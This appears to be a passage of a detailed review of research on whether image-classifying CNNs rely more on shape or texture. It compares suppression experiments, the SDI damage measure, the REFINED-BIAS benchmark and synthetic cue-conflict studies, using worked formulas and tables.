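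The researchers standardize these numbers so that a feature doesn't gain influence merely because its values are large. For each number, they subtract its average across the clean pictures and divide by its standard deviation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens the list. It finds the direction in which the clean pictures differ most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The researchers keep at most 512 of these directions. Some reduction is necessary because 800 pictures are far too few to estimate how well 147,000 features separate the categories.

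PCA doesn't use the category labels, so it may keep a direction that has little to do with the object, such as the overall brightness of the scene. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use them. It goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, explain, the aim is to bring the members of each category close together and move the categories far apart. For a single direction $\mathbf{v}$, *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) gives the quantity to maximize as

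$$\rho(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{v}}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ describes how the category averages spread around the overall average, and $\mathbf{W}$ describes how members spread around their own category's average. With 16 categories, LDA can find at most 15 useful directions, just as the averages of two categories differ along only one line.

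Jiang and colleagues fit the standardization, PCA and LDA to the clean pictures only, then apply the same transformations to the suppressed pictures. If they refitted LDA to the blurred pictures, the new fit would use whatever still separates the categories, which could partly compensate for the damage. Refitting would also give each operator its own scale. The fixed space lets them measure both operators against the differences between categories before suppression.

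In this space, every picture $i$ under condition $c$ has a position $\mathbf{z}_i^c$. The condition is either "clean" or one setting of an operator. Category $k$ has $n_k$ pictures with an average position $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c$, and all pictures together have the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}^c$. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the categories are, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how widely pictures spread inside them:

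$$S_B^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k \left\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c - \boldsymbol{\mu}^c \right\rVert^2, \qquad S_W^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \left\lVert \mathbf{z}_i^c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k^c \right\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $y_i$ is the category of picture $i$. The ratio of the two gives the category separability $J$, and the SDI is the proportion of it that suppression removes:

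$$J_{\text{cond}} = \frac{S_B^c}{S_W^c + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{SDI}_c = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as separable as in the clean pictures, and an SDI of 1 means that their averages coincide. The SDI is negative if an operator makes the categories more separable.

Suppose there are two cats, two dogs and only one direction. The clean cats lie at positions 1 and 3, and the clean dogs at 7 and 9. The averages are 2 for cats, 8 for dogs and 5 overall. Each category average is 3 away from the overall average, so $S_B = 2 \times 3^2 + 2 \times 3^2 = 36$. Each animal is 1 away from its own category's average, so $S_W = 4$ and, leaving out $\epsilon$, $J = 9$. The other rows show what different kinds of suppression might do.

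| Condition | Cats | Dogs | $S_B$ | $S_W$ | $J$ | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Categories closer together | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Closer together and more spread out | 1, 5 | 5, 9 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.89 |
| All distances halved | 3, 4 | 6, 7 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

In the second row, the distance between the two averages shrinks by only a third, from 6 to 4, but the SDI is 0.56 because the formula squares distances. A dividing line at 5 would still separate every cat from every dog, so an SDI of 0.56 doesn't mean that 56% of the pictures have become unrecognizable. In the third row, one cat and one dog share a position, so no dividing line can separate them. In the last row, all distances shrink equally, so the categories overlap no more than before and the SDI stays at 0.

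### Comparing operators over their shared range

Jiang and colleagues tried many combinations of window size and σ for blur, and of mesh density and maximum displacement for grid distortion. For every combination, they calculated one SDI from the 800 pictures and, separately, the accuracy each network retained. Each combination gives one point on a graph of retained accuracy against SDI.

The researchers compare the trend in the blur points with the trend in the distortion points only where their SDI values overlap. For example, if blur produced values from 0.1 to 0.7 and distortion from 0.3 to 0.9, the comparison would run from 0.3 to 0.7. Outside that range, only one operator would have points at a given level of damage, and the researchers would have to guess how the other's trend continues.

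At a given SDI, lower retained accuracy under blur is interpreted as stronger reliance on texture, and lower retained accuracy under distortion as stronger reliance on shape. By this test, all five CNNs in the study relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

The matched comparison excludes colour because grayscale conversion has only one strength, so it yields a single point for each network and no trend. Grayscale conversion also caused the smallest loss of accuracy in every network in Jiang and colleagues' pilot study, but this can't establish that the networks rely least on colour, because the pilot compared ablations that did unequal damage to category information.

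### Alternative measures and acknowledged limits

Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with three measures of category separation other than the ratio of scatters and found broadly similar trends. The Mahalanobis distance gives the distance between two groups in units of their spread. A centroid margin typically compares a picture's distance from the centre of its own category with its distance from the nearest other centre. The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two probability distributions overlap, and accounts for differences in both spread and average position.

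This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the exact formula for $J$. But the measures are closely related, so we should expect some agreement. For the cats and dogs in the table, the Mahalanobis distances are 6, 4, 2 and 6, and $J$ is the square of half the distance. A more independent check would use different image features.

Jiang and colleagues describe the SDI as an estimate that reduces the problem of unequal damage, and they don't claim that two operators with the same SDI are equivalent. The index is a single number for all 16 categories, so blur and distortion could have the same SDI even if blur mainly confused cats with dogs and distortion mainly confused bottles with knives. Jiang and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the operators, networks, photographs and reference features they used.

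Matching also does not isolate shape from texture. In the low-level measurements, blur reduced edge similarity to 0.787 and distortion reduced local variance to 0.811, so each operator also affected the feature it was supposed to spare. Part of a network's loss under blur may therefore come from weakened outlines, even when both operators have the same SDI.

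## The case for isolating or opposing the cues

Two operators matched by the damage they do can still each affect both cues. Two works from 2026 address this problem with different images. Kim and colleagues show networks one cue at a time, in images that people can recognize from that cue alone. Kayyam sets the cues against each other again, but in artificial pictures simple enough that either cue can be removed completely. A standard ResNet-50 handles Kim and colleagues' shape and texture images about equally well, but Kayyam's small CNNs follow texture.

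### Kim and colleagues' objections to cue conflict

Burgert and colleagues had objected that style transfer carries fragments of outline along with the texture. Kim and colleagues tested for this leakage by comparing networks' accuracy in each category on cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both kinds of drawing, and accuracy on the texture cue should not. Instead, accuracy on the shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue correlated with accuracy on the drawings too.

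Style transfer also does not control the balance between the cues. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognizable. Classifying this image as an elephant is poor evidence that a network prefers texture, because hardly any of the keyboard's shape is visible.

Their third objection concerns the shape bias formula. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%:

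$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The second network is ten times as accurate with either cue. The example also illustrates the flaw that Doshi and colleagues pointed out. If the second network's texture accuracy fell from 20% to 5%, its shape bias would rise to 0.94.

Finally, the cue-conflict test considers only some of the labels a network can give. Suppose a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not one of the labels considered. The test then records "cat", which may happen to be the correct shape. On average, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all labels counted. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The restriction therefore changes the balance between the cues as well as the totals. One reason for the restriction is that the people in the original experiment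 also chose from 16 categories.

### Images with one cue each

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 categories derived from ImageNet. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. In each category, ten images came from ImageNet and most of the rest came from the web.

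To make a shape image, they isolate the object with a segmentation model, blur its interior to weaken the texture and draw the remaining contours as white lines on black. They keep the inner contours because a silhouette is often not enough to identify an object. An iPod and a comic book, for example, are both rectangles. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from the object's interior and rearrange them without leaving a visible grid. They remove failed images by hand, but repeating the main tests without this step leads to the same conclusions.

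The recipe blurs images and shuffles their patches, much like the suppression experiments it is meant to improve on. But Kim and colleagues apply these changes until only one cue should remain, then check whether people can still name the object. They concede that completely separating texture from leftover impressions of shape is still an open problem.

The score uses the rank of the correct category among all the labels the network can give:

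$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r$ is the rank of the correct answer. If a network ranks the right category first, second and fourth on three shape images, its shape sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$. Its accuracy would be only 0.33, because a correct answer ranked second scores zero, the same as one ranked hundredth. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This is still a ratio, but they report both sensitivities with it.

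An online study with 88 people tested whether the cues are recognizable. 66 participants saw REFINED-BIAS images and 22 saw the older cue-conflict images. After seeing three ordinary photographs from each category, each participant made 100 classifications, half by shape and half by texture. Fleiss' kappa measures how much the participants agreed, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

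| | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | Shape agreement (kappa) | Texture agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict images | 78% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The new images are clearly easier to recognize, although the comparison somewhat overstates the difference. People who saw the cue-conflict images had the harder task of naming both the shape and the texture in the same picture. Everyone who saw the REFINED-BIAS images did the shape section first, so Kim and colleagues tested eleven more people in the reverse order. This group scored 96% on shape and 91% on texture, which makes a large practice effect unlikely.

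### What the separate scores reveal

The table compares the new sensitivities with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the cue-conflict images, using the restricted list of labels. Adversarial training trains a network on pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. CMT-B combines convolution with self-attention.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
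|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50, long training on mixed pictures | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.205 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.738 |
| BagNet with nine-pixel windows | 0.052 | 0.719 | 0.065 |
| CMT-B | 0.887 | 0.623 | 0.299 |

The BagNet is a useful check. With such small windows, it should do badly on outlines and reasonably well on texture, and it does.

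Strong adversarial training more than tripled the ResNet-50's cue-conflict shape bias but made the network worse at recognizing both shape and texture images. Training on mixed pictures raised both shape and texture sensitivity but hardly changed the shape bias. Ranking these networks by shape bias would put the adversarially trained one far ahead, even though it has the lowest shape sensitivity of the three ResNet-50s. Storing a network's weights with progressively fewer bits to save memory also raised its cue-conflict shape bias while lowering both sensitivities.

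Kim and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark detects the effects of training methods that should encourage the use of shape. They compared 32 ResNet-50s, including a standard one, and found significantly higher shape preference for all four methods expected to increase it. Adversarial training, which they expected to favour neither cue, made no significant difference. The cue-conflict test detected only two of the four expected effects and showed a strong effect for adversarial training.

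This validation is weaker than it looks. Two of the groups contained only three networks each, so the lack of a significant result means little. One of these groups was trained on images with misleading textures, and all three of its networks had a higher cue-conflict shape bias than the standard network, as expected. The test also assumes that the researchers know in advance what each training method does. They could be wrong, so a benchmark that matches their expectations is not necessarily more accurate than one that doesn't.

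The choice of categories matters too. When Kim and colleagues used categories without such distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four expected effects was significant, but the effect of adversarial training was. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. That may be so, but results from such categories are harder to apply to ImageNet as a whole, where a dog has both an outline and fur, and neither may be enough to identify the breed.

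### Comparability again

Kim and colleagues want the shape and texture images to be about equally recognizable, and Jiang and colleagues want blur and distortion to do about equal damage, so both want comparable amounts of category information. A network's score on texture images depends on how well it uses texture and how much category information the images contain, just as a drop in accuracy depends on how much the network relies on the suppressed feature and how much damage the suppression does. If the texture images were badly smudged, low texture sensitivity would show only that the images were poor.

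REFINED-BIAS does not fully meet this demand, because its shape and texture images are not equally recognizable to either people or CNNs. People recognized 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images, but ImageNet-trained CNNs did better on texture, recognizing on average 63% of the texture images and 46% of the shape images.

Adjusting the images until CNNs classified both sets equally well wouldn't help, because it would erase the difference the benchmark is supposed to measure. Human accuracy is a more independent standard. People find the shape images easier, but the standard ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to both cues, so it would still lean towards texture relative to people. This comparison is rough, however, because people chose from a short list of categories and the network's score uses all its labels.

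The images also differ in ways that recognizability doesn't capture. The texture images consist of pieces of photographs, while the shape images are white lines on black, unlike almost anything in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues turned to style transfer because of this problem. Kim and colleagues answer that CNNs recognize far more of their images than of the cue-conflict ones, which shows that the problem is smaller but not that it affects both cues equally. The categories differ as well, and a strawberry's surface might be easier to recognize than an hourglass's outline.

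Doshi and colleagues isolate shape in a way that avoids some of these differences. They generate visual anagrams, pairs of images made from exactly the same patches but arranged to look like different objects. A network therefore needs to use the spatial relations between patches to classify both images correctly. But the test has no counterpart for texture, so it measures how well a network handles overall shape, not whether it uses shape more than texture.

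REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network performs with one cue alone, not how well it performs without that cue, so even perfectly matched images would not show how much the network relies on the cue. Retained accuracy gives a separate number for each feature, although Kim and colleagues criticize Burgert and colleagues for using ratios.

### Kayyam's argument against suppression

Kayyam objects that suppression leaves some of the targeted cue behind, and also holds that shape is harder to remove than texture. Painting a striped square grey removes the stripes and leaves the square. Removing the square but keeping the stripes is harder, because stripes have to fill some region and every region has a border. Kayyam suggests that this asymmetry alone may help explain why human perception is often shape-biased.

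The asymmetry makes suppression results harder to compare, but it doesn't obviously favour his conclusion. If shuffling leaves a good deal of shape intact, the drop in accuracy should underestimate reliance on shape, which would make Burgert and colleagues' result stronger. The asymmetry weakens that result only if shuffling also damages other information, for instance by cutting through patterns larger than a tile.

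In the abstract of the ICML paper *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes the bias to architecture rather than to data or optimization alone. He blames the small reach of convolution and the use of pooling, which summarizes nearby responses in one number and so discards exact positions. He therefore expects that more data and altered training pictures will not be enough. He recommends new architectures, such as networks that have feedback connections or explicitly represent how parts form a whole.

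### Gratings and dots

To compare the two methods under the same conditions, Kayyam trained networks on pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square contained a grating of parallel lines and every circle contained dots, so a network could solve the task with either cue. The objects varied in size and position against a neutral background. There were 5,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures.

The test had four conditions:

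- shape and texture paired as in training
- the pairing reversed, with dots in squares and gratings in circles
- texture only, with the pattern filling the whole picture
- shape only, with the texture neutralized

Kayyam tested a CNN, a small ViT, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a sparse CNN. An MLP connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, and nothing in its design encodes which pixels are neighbours. The sparse CNN keeps only some of its internal responses active, which is meant to favour larger structures. Kayyam trained each network from scratch on unaltered pictures for ten passes through the data, and averaged ten runs per condition.

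All four networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, the networks followed texture, so their accuracy collapsed when scored by shape. They were also consistently more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. He concludes that cue conflict and suppression agree once researchers control the images properly. The sparse CNN relied less on texture, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and the other of clothing.

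A strength of the design is that either cue identifies the category perfectly, so removing one leaves all the information an ideal observer would need. The two removals are equally damaging in that sense, since neither reduces the category information available to such an observer.

The cues are not equally conspicuous. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the shapes differ by about 31 pixels at the corners, while the texture fills the whole object. In the texture-only condition, the texture fills the whole picture, so the network receives more texture than it did in training.

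The results for the other networks also weaken the claim about architecture. If convolution caused the preference for texture, the MLP should not share it. Kayyam himself says that an MLP's reliance on texture must come from the data alone, and the data could also explain the CNN's reliance on it.

### From 28 pixels to ImageNet

Earlier experiments suggest that a network's preference between cues depends heavily on how much of each cue is in the picture. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18s on synthetic pictures that each combined two features from three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then recombined the features and recorded which one determined the network's classification. The networks tended to follow the feature that covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the large and small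 features reversed the ranking. When the pixel counts were similar, the networks showed no strong preference for shape, texture or colour.

The same principle worked on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Wolff and Wolff removed the background texture from the original cue-conflict images, and the network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the objects to half their width, which halves the length of the outline but leaves only a quarter of the textured area, the bias reached 87.7%. Training and architecture can't explain the change because the network was the same throughout. But the shrunken images were harder to classify. The share that the network classified by either cue fell from 66.3% to 57.1%.

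Kayyam can point to conflicting evidence. He favours the design that Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled an object's silhouette with the texture of another object and left the background plain. In that experiment, shape seemed to play some role for man-made things but little or none for animals. Wolff and Wolff suspect that their own result differs because style transfer keeps the contours inside an object, such as the line between a cat's leg and its body, while a silhouette lacks them. They did not test this explanation directly.

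Kayyam's result also depends on the particular shapes and textures. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on synthetic pictures 224 pixels wide in which shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, as in Kayyam's experiment. A simple classifier could read shape from the networks' internal activity considerably better than it could read texture, both before and after training. This doesn't directly contradict Kayyam, because Hermann and Lampinen measured what the networks represented, not which cue determined their answers when the two conflicted. But it shows that convolution doesn't always favour texture, even when both cues are perfectly reliable.

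Hermann and colleagues had already compared the two cues with Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers therefore traced texture bias to training on ImageNet. One cause seems to be the usual training on random crops, which often cut off part of the object. Replacing these with central crops raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

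Newer experiments suggest that a model's use of shape depends on how reliable texture was during training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small CNN and a small ViT to name shapes whose textures usually predicted the correct answer. When texture and shape later conflicted, the CNN named the correct shape in only 5.6% of cases and the ViT in 3.8%. The same CNN architecture reached 81.2% when it was first trained on images with random textures, so the order of training made the difference.

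Park and colleagues also found that better training can reduce the use of texture but later training can quickly undo the benefit, which supports Kayyam's doubts about training as a remedy. On small photographs with added textures, networks first trained with unreliable textures named the correct object in 30.5% of conflicts. This fell to 4.7% after a single pass through data in which texture was highly predictive, and to zero after 48 passes.

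None of this shows that ImageNet-trained CNNs recognize whole objects by their shape. In the abstract of his paper, Kayyam attributes most evidence for shape bias to local fragments, and Baker and colleagues similarly concluded that CNNs use some local shape features but not global shape. Burgert and colleagues' main finding also concerns local shape, so the disagreement is partly about whether a wheel or a cat's ear should count as shape. Squares and circles help little here because a network can identify a square from a single corner.

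## What reversed the shape and texture result

Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs rely more on shape than on texture, and Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Jiang and colleagues made the damage to category information comparable, but they also replaced the patch shuffle with grid distortion and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. The published figures suggest that these new operators account for most of the reversal.

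### The matched comparison

Jiang and colleagues tested five networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) on photographs altered at many strengths of blur and distortion (the exact ranges are in a supplement). At comparable SDI, all five retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion.

The matched accuracies appear only as curves on a graph. The text gives the direction of the result, but not the range of SDI values that the two operators share or even a rough size for the gap.

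Exact figures are available for the pilot study, which used only the blur and distortion settings from the low-level measurements. Jiang and colleagues chose these settings as representative examples and did not match them by SDI. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy each CNN retained.

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Blur minus distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.13 | 72.27 | −8.14 |
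| ConvNeXt | 64.42 | 74.52 | −10.10 |
| EfficientNet | 75.49 | 72.65 | +2.84 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.51 | 70.00 | −3.49 |
| MobileNetV4 | 70.96 | 72.09 | −1.13 |
| Mean | 68.30 | 72.31 | −4.01 |

Four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur, so for them the ranking had changed before any matching. EfficientNet was the exception.

Some of these differences are small. MobileNetV4's difference of 1.13 percentage points is at most nine of the 800 photographs. If a network's failures under the two operators were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 photographs. It is probably somewhat lower, because a network is likely to fail on a difficult photograph under both operators. Even so, only ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt clearly do worse under blur. The other three differences, including EfficientNet's, could be due to the choice of photographs.

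In the pilot study, EfficientNet retained less accuracy under distortion than under blur, but at equal SDI it retained more. If accuracy falls steadily as the SDI rises, and both pilot settings lie in the shared range, the pilot's distortion must have had a higher SDI than its blur. Every network was tested on the same altered photographs, so the other four CNNs lost more accuracy under blur even though the blur did less damage. Matching the two would require a stronger blur or a weaker distortion, and either would widen that gap. Matching therefore seems to have strengthened a result that most of the networks already showed, and to have changed the order only for EfficientNet.

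### The contribution of each new operator

The size of the reversal is easiest to see as a gap between two retained accuracies:

$$G = R_{\text{texture}} - R_{\text{shape}}$$

$R_{\text{texture}}$ is the percentage of accuracy a network retains when texture is weakened, and $R_{\text{shape}}$ is the percentage it retains when shape is weakened. A positive gap ($R_{\text{texture}} > R_{\text{shape}}$) is usually taken to mean that the network relies more on shape than on texture, and a negative gap the reverse.

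In the main experiment of Burgert and colleagues, the gap between the bilateral filter and the six-by-six shuffle was 79.5 − 27.6 = 51.9 points for the standard ResNet-50. In the pilot study, the gap was 64.13 − 72.27 = −8.14 points for the ResNet-50 used there. The two gaps differed by 60 points without any matching.

Combining figures from the two studies gives a rough idea of how much each new operator contributed. In the table below, the first row comes from Burgert and colleagues and the last from Jiang and colleagues. The two middle rows are estimates because each pairs an operator from one study with an operator from the other. Jiang and colleagues say only that their ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, so the table combines its results with those of both versions Burgert and colleagues tested.

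| Shape operator | Texture operator | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | Bilateral filter | +51.9 | +24.9 | +30.4 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | Gaussian blur | +36.5 | +2.3 | +3.8 |
| Grid distortion | Bilateral filter | +7.2 | +14.4 | +16.5 |
| Grid distortion | Gaussian blur | −8.1 | −8.1 | −10.1 |

In all three columns, replacing either operator alone narrows the gap but leaves it positive, while replacing both makes it negative. For the standard ResNet-50, the new shape operator accounts for about three quarters of the change. For the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, which are much more robust to shuffling, the new texture operator accounts for about two thirds.

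These estimates are rough. The two studies selected photographs by the same procedure, but they may have used differently trained versions of each network and scored the answers differently. Burgert and colleagues required a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the highest-ranked category instead, the modern ResNet-50 retained 66.5% under shuffling, which would change the table's +2.3 to −2.4. The smallest gaps are therefore too uncertain to show whether blur alone would reverse the result for a modern network.

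Burgert and colleagues' second set of operators did pair Gaussian blur with rotated tiles, and blur was not enough to reverse the result there.

Blur unsurprisingly does more harm than the bilateral filter. It removes more texture but also damages the gradients more, so a network could lose accuracy under blur for either reason.

### Two ways of disrupting shape

Jiang and colleagues dropped the patch shuffle because it creates seams and mixes object and background. Burgert and colleagues ran a control experiment with copied seams and found that the seams are a serious problem for some networks and a minor one for others. The table gives the percentage of accuracy retained with an eight-by-eight grid and the share of the total loss that the seams alone caused.

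| Network | Seams only | Full shuffle | Share of loss from seams alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0 | 6.9 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 | 14% |

Seams could explain most of the loss for the modern ResNet-50, but they explain very little of it for ConvNeXtV2. The control leaves the tiles in place, so it can't show how much the mixing of object and background matters.

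Grid distortion avoids both problems, but it may leave intact the shapes that CNNs use. Jiang and colleagues don't name their software, but their two settings closely resemble those of *GridDistortion* in Albumentations, a widely used image-processing library. That tool's distortion limit has a default of 0.3 and a maximum of 1, so their displacement limit of 0.8 would be strong. Even then, neighboring parts generally stay together. A cat's ear may become wider or narrower, but it is still an ear on top of a head. A six-by-six shuffle, by contrast, may cut the ear in two and put one half below the paws.

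The low-level scores don't capture this difference because they fall even when edges have only moved. The two shape scores average 0.119 for grid distortion and 0.176 for the six-by-six shuffle, which would make distortion more destructive. But the standard ResNet-50 retained only 27.6% of its accuracy under the shuffle, while the pilot study's ResNet-50 retained 72.3% under distortion.

Training may also make networks tolerant of stretching in particular. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) compared the effect of a smooth deformation on a network's output with the effect of a random change of the same size:

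$$R_f = \frac{\left\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \right\rangle}{\left\langle \lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \right\rangle}$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\tau x$ is the smoothly deformed picture, $x+\eta$ is the picture with the random change, and the angle brackets are averages over many pictures and changes. The ratio was close to 1 before training, so the network was about equally sensitive to smooth deformations and random changes. Training reduced the ratio by several orders of magnitude in the best architectures of the time, on four image collections including ImageNet. The ratio stayed near 1 in simpler networks.

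A trained CNN might therefore rely on a cat's outline and still recognize that outline after stretching. High retained accuracy under distortion would then show tolerance of stretched shapes rather than low reliance on shape. But this tolerance may not extend to distortions as strong as the one in the pilot study, where the CNNs lost more than a quarter of their accuracy on average.

### What counts as shape

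Researchers disagree even about what a single operator, tile shuffling, tests. Burgert and colleagues use coarse and fine shuffles to test two kinds of shape, whereas Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, treat shape as one property and finer shuffles as destroying more of it. They trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet with guidance from a network trained on event-camera recordings, which emphasize edges because event cameras register changes in brightness. As the tiles became smaller, the guided network lost accuracy faster than an ordinary ResNet-34, which Kihara and colleagues take as support for the guided network's shape bias. The shuffling damaged the images equally for both networks, so unequal damage from different operators can't explain the difference.

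Shape can also mean the arrangement of parts. Baker and Elder tested whether people and networks use this arrangement by cutting silhouettes in half horizontally, mirroring one half and rejoining the two. According to *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, people became much worse at recognizing the objects, while networks did about as well as on the intact silhouettes. Doshi and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't change symmetrical objects, so it is an imperfect test. In their own test, which uses pairs of visual anagrams, a network succeeds only when it recognizes both images in a pair. A ViT with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet succeeded on 24% of the pairs, while another with about 75% accuracy succeeded on 78%. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore differ greatly in how well they use the arrangement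 of parts.

Grid distortion mostly preserves this arrangement, since a bear's head stays above its legs, and it leaves many local parts recognizable. It mainly changes the exact proportions and the course of the contours. The two results are therefore compatible, because CNNs could rely heavily on local parts, less on fine texture and even less on exact proportions. Burgert and colleagues would then be right about local shape, and Jiang and colleagues about the kind of shape that distortion disrupts.

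The other possibility is that the fine shuffle destroys too much information. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported signs of this long before the current dispute. Adversarially trained CNNs were generally more sensitive to shuffling than ordinary ones, but with an eight-by-eight grid all the networks had similar accuracy, largely because so much information was gone. The images had low resolution, so shuffling destroyed more than it would in the larger images of the later studies. The six-by-six shuffle in those studies may therefore leave much more information.

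### An experiment to separate the causes

Nobody appears to have published an SDI for the patch shuffle or the bilateral filter, so it is unknown whether Burgert and colleagues' result would hold if their own operators were matched on SDI.

A crossed experiment could show how much matching SDI and the choice of operators each contributed to the reversal. Researchers would pair each of the two shape operators with each of the two texture operators, as in the table of gaps above, and compare every pair at the published settings and again at equal SDI. All eight comparisons would use the same photographs, trained networks and scoring rule. The change in a pair's gap between the published settings and equal SDI would measure the effect of matching. Differences between the pairs' gaps at equal SDI would measure the effect of the operators.

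If unequal damage produced Burgert and colleagues' result, their shuffle and bilateral filter would favour shape at the published settings but texture at equal SDI. If the choice of operators produced it, the same pair would still favour shape at equal SDI, while distortion and blur would favour texture. Unequal damage could also explain much of the gap but not all of it, for example if matching SDI reduced the standard ResNet-50's gap from 52 points to 20.

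Patch shuffle is hard to match with the bilateral filter, however, because the filter may be too mild to reach the SDI of a six-by-six shuffle at any reasonable setting. Researchers could use a coarser shuffle, but according to Burgert and colleagues, that disrupts global rather than local shape, so the comparison would no longer test the same feature. Shuffling only some of the tiles in a six-by-six grid would be better, because it would reduce the damage without changing the tile size.

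The experiment would require no training, and Burgert and colleagues needed only one to ten minutes to evaluate a network on a dataset. Even measuring only the SDI of their six-by-six shuffle and of their bilateral filter would help. If the two values were similar, unequal damage as measured by the SDI could not explain why shape came out ahead. If the shuffle's SDI were much higher, the original ranking would be in doubt, though it could still be correct.

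## Which yardstick should measure category damage

Knowing the SDI of the patch shuffle and the bilateral filter would help only if the SDI is a good measure of damage. Any such measure needs a reference observer to judge how much category information an altered picture still contains. Jiang and colleagues use a fixed set of image features, but people or a classifier trained on the altered pictures could do the same job. Their results can differ because each observer registers only the information it can use.

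### Fixed features

The SDI uses the same handcrafted features whichever network is under test, so a network's own weaknesses can't distort the estimate of damage. The features also take little compute. The estimate is not quite independent of networks, however, because the test photographs were selected largely by a ResNet-50's confidence.

The main weakness is that Jiang and colleagues fit the feature space and measure separability on the same 800 pictures. LDA searches for directions that separate the categories. In a space with enough dimensions, it will find some even if the labels are arbitrary, which is called overfitting. For example, a straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless all three points lie on one line.

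A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. It does not come from Jiang and colleagues, and it assumes that they kept all 512 of the principal components they allowed and used LDA without any correction for small samples. Once the average picture is subtracted, 800 pictures can vary in at most 799 independent directions. Randomly assigned labels have no special relation to any of these directions, so 512 of them will on average explain 512/799 of the variation in the labels, or about 64%. The separability $J$ is roughly the explained share, $R^2$, divided by the unexplained share:

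$$R^2 \approx \frac{512}{799} = 0.64, \qquad J \approx \frac{R^2}{1-R^2} = \frac{512}{287} \approx 1.8$$

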